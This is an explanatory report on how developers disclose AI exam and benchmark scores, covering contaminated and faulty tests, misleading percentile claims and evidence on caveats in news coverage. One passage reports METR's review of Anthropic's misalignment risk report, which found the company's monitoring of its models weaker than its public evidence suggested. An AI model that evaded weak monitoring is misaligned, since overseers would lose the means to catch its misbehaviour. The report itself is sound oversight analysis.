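OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real open-source projects that developers widely used to compare models. In February 2026, the company said the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI had found that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the automated tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

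Memorised problems raise scores and faulty marking lowers them, so a reader cannot correct an old score by simply subtracting a few points. Branford and Kraft describe another problem with the original SWE-bench: developers may choose training examples that closely resemble the test. This can have much the same effect as memorisation.

Outsiders could have made the same checks on SWE-bench Verified because its problems are public, but public problems are also more likely to end up in training data. Private evidence avoids this risk but is harder for outsiders to check, as a review of Anthropic's safety claims shows.

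An Anthropic report judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developer did not intend) was low. In October, the evaluation group METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

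METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not overturn METR's conclusion about the overall risk. Someone with only the public report could have reached the same conclusion but trusted the monitoring too much, which would matter more as models become more capable.

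Anthropic deserves some credit for showing the material to an outside reviewer that was free to criticise it. The case supports the EU's demand for sample outputs, because a developer's summary of its evidence can give a different impression from the evidence itself. However, only the AI Office is entitled to those samples.

### Why developers hold information back

In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture and training data, citing competition and safety. Without the training data, outsiders could not check for themselves whether it included the exam questions. Concerns about cost and leaking tests can also limit what developers publish.

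Security is a strong reason to withhold some results. A detailed record of how a model answered questions about making viruses or breaking into networks could help an attacker. The same argument hardly applies to a bar exam, because a model's essays on contract law would be of little use to an attacker.

Test leakage is a good reason to keep questions private. NIST has started a programme that runs models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But a developer can keep the questions secret and still disclose the model version, its prompts, the number of runs and the people it compared the model with. It could also release a small sample of the questions, as the Berkeley team did with about a tenth of its work tasks.

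The cost of disclosure depends on the test. Writing down the prompt costs almost nothing and repeating a multiple-choice exam is cheap, but repeating a long test of professional work can be expensive. The Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 for each freelance project, so one run of about 240 projects could cost up to $36,000, and five runs up to $180,000, before paying the human graders. The rules make some allowance for cost, since the EU code lets smaller companies give less detail and California requires less from developers with lower revenue.

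Competition is a harder problem because it discourages even disclosures that take little effort. Branford and Kraft argue that high scores bring developers prestige, downloads and public trust. A company that publishes a wide margin of error or a disappointing result may look worse than a rival that says nothing, even if its own model is better. A rule for all developers would remove this disadvantage, which voluntary standards do little to reduce.

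A disclosure rule for exam scores could protect real trade secrets. Under SB 53, a developer that removes information from a published document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. The same approach to exam scores would at least let readers know that something was missing.

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, also tries to balance openness and secrecy. The article presents its authors' views, not the OECD's official position. It recommends common standards with room for local languages and uses, testing before and after release, and different tests for companies that build models and companies that deploy them. It also calls for wide consultation on how to develop evaluations.

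The article's most relevant proposal for exam claims is to train qualified examiners and find better ways of explaining results to different audiences, including business users and people affected by AI systems. It also calls for evaluations to protect proprietary information, but does not specify which details should be public when this conflicts with explaining the results. It suggests learning from assurance in financial services. In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines a company's private records and gives an opinion that investors can read, much as METR did with Anthropic's evidence.

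## Which disclosures would have corrected the exam claims

The researchers who tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on the bar and medical exams could have given readers nearly everything they needed to judge the scores without revealing a trade secret. Much of that information was already in their papers. Better disclosure could have corrected errors in the claims, such as ranking a model against the wrong group of candidates. It is less clear whether disclosure could have stopped readers from drawing wrong conclusions from true claims, such as concluding that a system that passes the bar exam is fit to practise law.

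### The 2023 headlines, rewritten

The table adds one disclosure at a time to the two original claims: that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam and that ChatGPT passed the medical licensing exam. The headlines are invented, but the facts in them come from the original studies and the re-analyses. Readers of any version could still assume that the system is ready for professional work, so the last column lists only other errors.

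| Disclosure | Bar exam headline | Medical exam headline | Errors that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure exam or sample questions | GPT-4 in top 10% on practice bar exam | ChatGPT passes sample medical questions | GPT-4's rank; whether ChatGPT reached the pass mark |
| Reference group | GPT-4 beats two-thirds of July bar candidates | ChatGPT passes medical exam but would rank near bottom of US students | Doubtful essay marks; whether ChatGPT reached the pass mark |
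| Unanswered questions | No change | ChatGPT falls short on medical exam with 36% to 57% | GPT-4's rank; ChatGPT now looks too weak |
| Essay graders | GPT-4 in top 10% on bar exam after its testers mark the essays | No change | GPT-4's rank; whether ChatGPT reached the pass mark |
| Variation between runs | Almost no change | ChatGPT passes medical exam but wavers on one question in five | The same two |
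| Contamination check | No change | No change | The same two |
| Commercial interest | GPT-4 in top 10% on bar exam, says team with legal AI firm | ChatGPT passes medical exam, says health start-up | The same two |
| Parts of the exam omitted | No change | ChatGPT passes medical exam without images or simulated patients | The same two |
| Work-sample result | GPT-4 in top 10% on bar exam and averages a pass on two legal tasks | ChatGPT passes medical exam, with no test on patients yet | The same two |

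For the bar exam, the reference group matters most, and it was the main fact missing from the published accounts. According to Martínez, the draft paper on the bar exam described the source of its percentile chart only as "a recent exam administration". Had the paper included the word "February", anyone who knew the exam well could have spotted the problem.

An accurate disclosure of how unanswered questions were scored can still mislead. ChatGPT scored 36% on Step 1 in the original study if every question is counted, but Yaneva and colleagues later measured more than 60%. A reader who saw only the lower figure would have badly underestimated ChatGPT, and only repeating the test could show that the figure was unusually low.

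Leaving out questions with images had a smaller effect. In the examiners' own test, ChatGPT averaged 68% on the text-only questions for Step 1 and 63% on the full set. For Step 2, it averaged 70% on both. Yaneva and colleagues note that radiology, dermatology and cardiology questions often include images, so a text-only score is weaker evidence of ability in those fields.

Some disclosures would have addressed a reasonable doubt without changing the headlines. The evidence against contamination, for example, would have given readers less reason to dismiss either score as memorised.

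The bar exam also included two performance tasks, which are close to work samples. Katz and colleagues had GPT-4 write one memo about a family law dispute and another about criminal law and legal ethics. GPT-4's narrow pass on these tasks is better evidence of its ability to do legal work than its multiple-choice score, though the exam supplied all the documents.

The most useful corrections would fit in a headline, such as "GPT-4 passes practice bar exam, outscoring two-thirds of July candidates" or "ChatGPT nears pass mark on text-only sample medical questions."

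Correcting the rank, however, would do little to change what people infer from exams about everyday work. Someone who judges AI by human standards would expect a lawyer at either the 68th or the 90th percentile to copy the dates from a contract correctly, so both ranks would lead to almost the same estimate of AI's ability to do simple tasks.

### From the paper to the headline

Many of the conditions were public in 2023, so it matters whether journalists report such details. Research on health news offers much better evidence about this than research on AI does.

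Errors often start with the researchers. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues looked for "spin", a slanted account of results, in reports of 41 medical trials in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* (2012). When the paper's abstract contained spin, the press release and news stories repeated it in 16 of 17 cases. When the abstract had none, only 3 of 24 press releases introduced any. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues point out in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016) that scientists approve the university press releases in which many exaggerations first appear. An accurate rank in the abstract of OpenAI's GPT-4 report might therefore have done more good than a detailed appendix.

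Journalists also add their own exaggeration, even when they write for experts. In *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, Buhse, Rahn and colleagues (2018) examined 176 medical news reports on the website of the official journal for German physicians. They rated how strongly each headline claimed that one thing caused another, on a five-step scale from neutral to unconditional, and compared this with the original study's conclusions. The headline's claim was stronger than the study's in 80 cases (45%) and weaker in nine.

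Of 137 headlines that stated a cause without qualification, 65 had an article that made a weaker claim. One headline said that fresh fruit prevents heart disease and death, but the article included doubts that fruit alone explained the difference.

A cautious press release did not guarantee a cautious headline either. Of the reports with a matching press release, 78 had an unconditional headline, and for 46 of those the press release had made a weaker claim. Similarly, the first paper put ChatGPT "at or near" the pass mark, but headlines announced a pass.

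The German figure covers only claims about cause, so it is not a general error rate for headlines. It also depends on the original study's conclusion being correct, since a headline that repeated GPT-4's 90th percentile result would count as accurate.

### Whether caveats survive in the news

In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested whether better press releases lead to better news. Nine UK press offices sent them 312 health press releases before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each release to receive one or both of two suggested edits, or only a trivial change of wording. One edit matched the strength of the headline and main claim to the evidence, for instance by changing "wine raises cancer risk" to "wine may raise cancer risk" for a study that could not show cause. The other added a sentence on whether the study could show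 cause and effect. Press officers could refuse the changes.

The first two columns of the table compare the resulting news between the randomly assigned groups. The last two compare it by what the published press release contained, regardless of assignment.

| Share of news with this feature | Suggestion assigned | Not assigned | Press release had the feature | Press release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
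| Headline matches the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim matches the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| Statement about cause and effect | 15% | 10% | 20% | Under 1% |

The only statistically significant difference between the assigned groups was in headlines, and it was small. But the trial was a weak test, because press officers rejected many suggestions and often wrote cautiously without being prompted. For example, the suggestions raised the share of press releases with a statement about cause and effect only from 17% to 40%.

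The last two columns show larger differences, but these could partly reflect other things, such as careful press offices working with careful journalists. That explanation is less convincing for the explicit statements, because journalists almost never included one unless the press release did. Press releases probably can get caveats into the news, but even when a release included one, four out of five stories left it out. A developer should therefore put the most important condition inside the claim itself, as in "practice bar exam", rather than in a later sentence.

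Companies may fear that cautious claims will get less coverage. Adams and colleagues found no sign of this when they assigned more careful claims to some press releases, as 55% attracted news with or without them. An earlier observational study, *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, likewise found no evidence that exaggeration attracted more coverage. OpenAI's releases attract attention anyway, so cautious claims would probably have put its coverage at even less risk than a university press office's.

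Publicity about exaggeration may also help. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report that exaggerated causal claims became less common, though something other than publicity could have caused the change.

### Whether readers use the caveats they see

Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) give some reason to doubt the common objection that readers skip caveats. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, they rewrote 30 real news stories about drugs to remove exaggeration, changing the headlines and adding cautions. Then 900 members of an online patient community, mostly patients themselves, each read one story in its original or rewritten form and rated how likely the drug was to help patients, from 0 to 10.

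| Type of study in the news story | Original story | Rewritten story |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal study | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Early trial in people, not randomised | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 |

These are large differences for a single article. Because the rewritten stories had new headlines as well as cautions, the trials cannot show which change caused the differences. The participants may also have read more carefully than most people, since they were the few who answered a mailing of more than 80,000 emails.

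In the rewritten stories, the standard caution for laboratory studies said that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for patients, yet the average rating was still 5.8 out of 10. The scale did not ask for a percentage, but the rating suggests that many readers remained much too hopeful.

Experts respond to exaggeration too, though apparently less strongly. The review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* describes a randomised trial in which cancer researchers rated a treatment 0.71 points more beneficial when the abstract they read contained spin. So the wording of an exam claim could also sway an official with professional training.

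### Experiments with warnings about AI

Chatbots usually carry a short warning such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared that warning with more detailed ones in an experiment with 500 US adults. One group saw only the standard line beneath sample conversations about health. The others first read a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example of a bad answer, and had to wait five seconds before moving on.

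The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about AI in general. Explaining why language models make such mistakes had no statistically significant further effect. This suggests that a short warning about the task at hand can produce most of the reduction in trust, which partly answers the objection that long disclosures obscure the main point. However, Zhou and colleagues did not test length separately, and news readers can skip a warning that these participants had to look at.

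Lower trust is not necessarily more accurate. Participants who read the cards were no more confident about when to use a chatbot, and the study did not check whether their choices improved. But the warnings affected some uses more than others. They made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, while people still preferred chatbots for company when lonely.

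*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) tested whether the position of a disclaimer matters, using short advice texts and only 52 participants. Moving the disclaimer or setting it in bold made no significant difference to how much participants felt it had influenced them. One participant trusted the AI more because of the disclaimer, taking it as a sign that the AI was aware of its limits. The measure is doubtful, though, because participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, and at no more than 3.40 when there was one.

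Information about an AI system's performance may be more useful than a warning. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had 272 people guess whether a person earned more than $80,000. Most had help from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, while others also learned its overall accuracy, its confidence in each answer or its accuracy for similar people. This information improved people's results. The confidence and similar-person accuracy figures, which varied from case to case, also helped people tell when to trust the system.

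An exam score is like the overall accuracy figure in that experiment, while a result on a particular kind of legal or medical work is more like the accuracy figure for similar people, which is an argument for publishing results by task. But the participants made 40 paid decisions and learned after each one whether they were right, so they had far more practice than a newspaper reader gets.

None of these experiments tested a caveat attached to an exam score. Hou and colleagues ran the one that most resembled news coverage, and found that removing human-like language from articles about AI barely changed readers' views. Rules about wording should therefore focus on facts such as what a developer tested, which seem more likely to affect readers than whether an article says a model "thinks".

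### Stronger rules for claims

The simplest stronger rule would require a developer to state what a score does not show. For the bar exam, the developer could state that nobody had tested whether GPT-4 could question a client or find a real case. It could add that the exam covers general legal principles instead of the law of any particular state, a limit that Martínez points out and that most people outside the profession would not know. Such a statement would take almost no effort to write. The health studies suggest that it would change some readers' minds but that most news stories would leave it out.

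A second rule would require developers to report a work-sample result beside every exam result. A reader who sees that GPT-4 scored 71% on medical exam questions but 28% on matching patient cases is unlikely to treat the exam score as a measure of readiness for practice. The rule would have been hard to follow in early 2023, when few work-sample tests existed. A developer without a result could write "not tested on professional work", which would still be useful to a patient or a regulator.

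A third option is to require evidence before anyone claims that a system matches a professional. The FTC's order against DoNotPay already does this for one company's legal services. A general rule would have applied to few of the 2023 claims, because "top 10% of test takers" compares GPT-4 with exam candidates and is not a claim that it can do a lawyer's job. The rule would have covered Illinois Tech's statement that a program could perform complex legal tasks as well as humans only if it applied to universities as well as companies. It should also allow well-supported claims. Microsoft, for example, could still report that its system diagnosed simulated cases more accurately than generalist physicians, as long as it stated the comparison.

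Independent testing is the most demanding of the four. Martínez argues that releasing models without accurate and transparent assessments, including third-party ones, could lead people to misuse the models. But independent testing alone would not have lowered the multiple-choice scores, as later repeats of both tests showed.

Independent testers would have been more valuable for the parts of the claims that depended on judgment or private data. Trained bar graders could have marked GPT-4's essays alongside those of human candidates without knowing which were which. NCBE, which holds candidates' scores, could have calculated GPT-4's rank properly. The main drawback is delay, because an exam board would need access to a model before its release to correct a headline in time.

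### Favourable tests and real progress

None of these rules stops a developer from choosing which result to promote. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 ranked 80 percentile points above GPT-3.5 on the bar exam. Martínez notes that the gain was 40 points on the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, 36 on the verbal part of the GRE and zero on the GRE's writing test. OpenAI published all these results but put the bar exam first. Specialists were able to notice the pattern because the other results were public, but most readers heard only about the bar exam, where the gain was largest.

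Requiring developers to name their headline test before running it, or to report the range of results beside the best one, would help prevent selective reporting. OpenAI could have stated in one sentence that GPT-4's gains over its predecessor ranged from zero to 80 percentile points, depending on the exam. Requiring a work-sample result would not solve the problem, since a developer could still pick a flattering one.

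The opposite danger is that officials who read a result with many caveats will dismiss real progress. Nobody appears to have tested this on officials. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives some grounds for concern, because the warnings lowered trust and the experiment did not check whether trust had been too high to begin with. An official who saw ChatGPT's 36% on Step 1, with every condition correctly stated, might reasonably have put off thinking about medical chatbots for years.

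Adding the previous model's score would reduce that risk in a few words. Katz and colleagues gave several models the same multiple-choice bar questions. GPT-3.5 answered 45% correctly, ChatGPT 49% and GPT-4 76%, while guessing would score 25% on average. The comparison shows progress without using a percentile, so an error in the reference group cannot distort it.

Even failing scores can be informative when readers see them in sequence. After GPT-3.5 failed in December 2022, two researchers noted how much it had improved on an earlier model and suggested that a model could pass within 18 months. GPT-4 passed about three months later.
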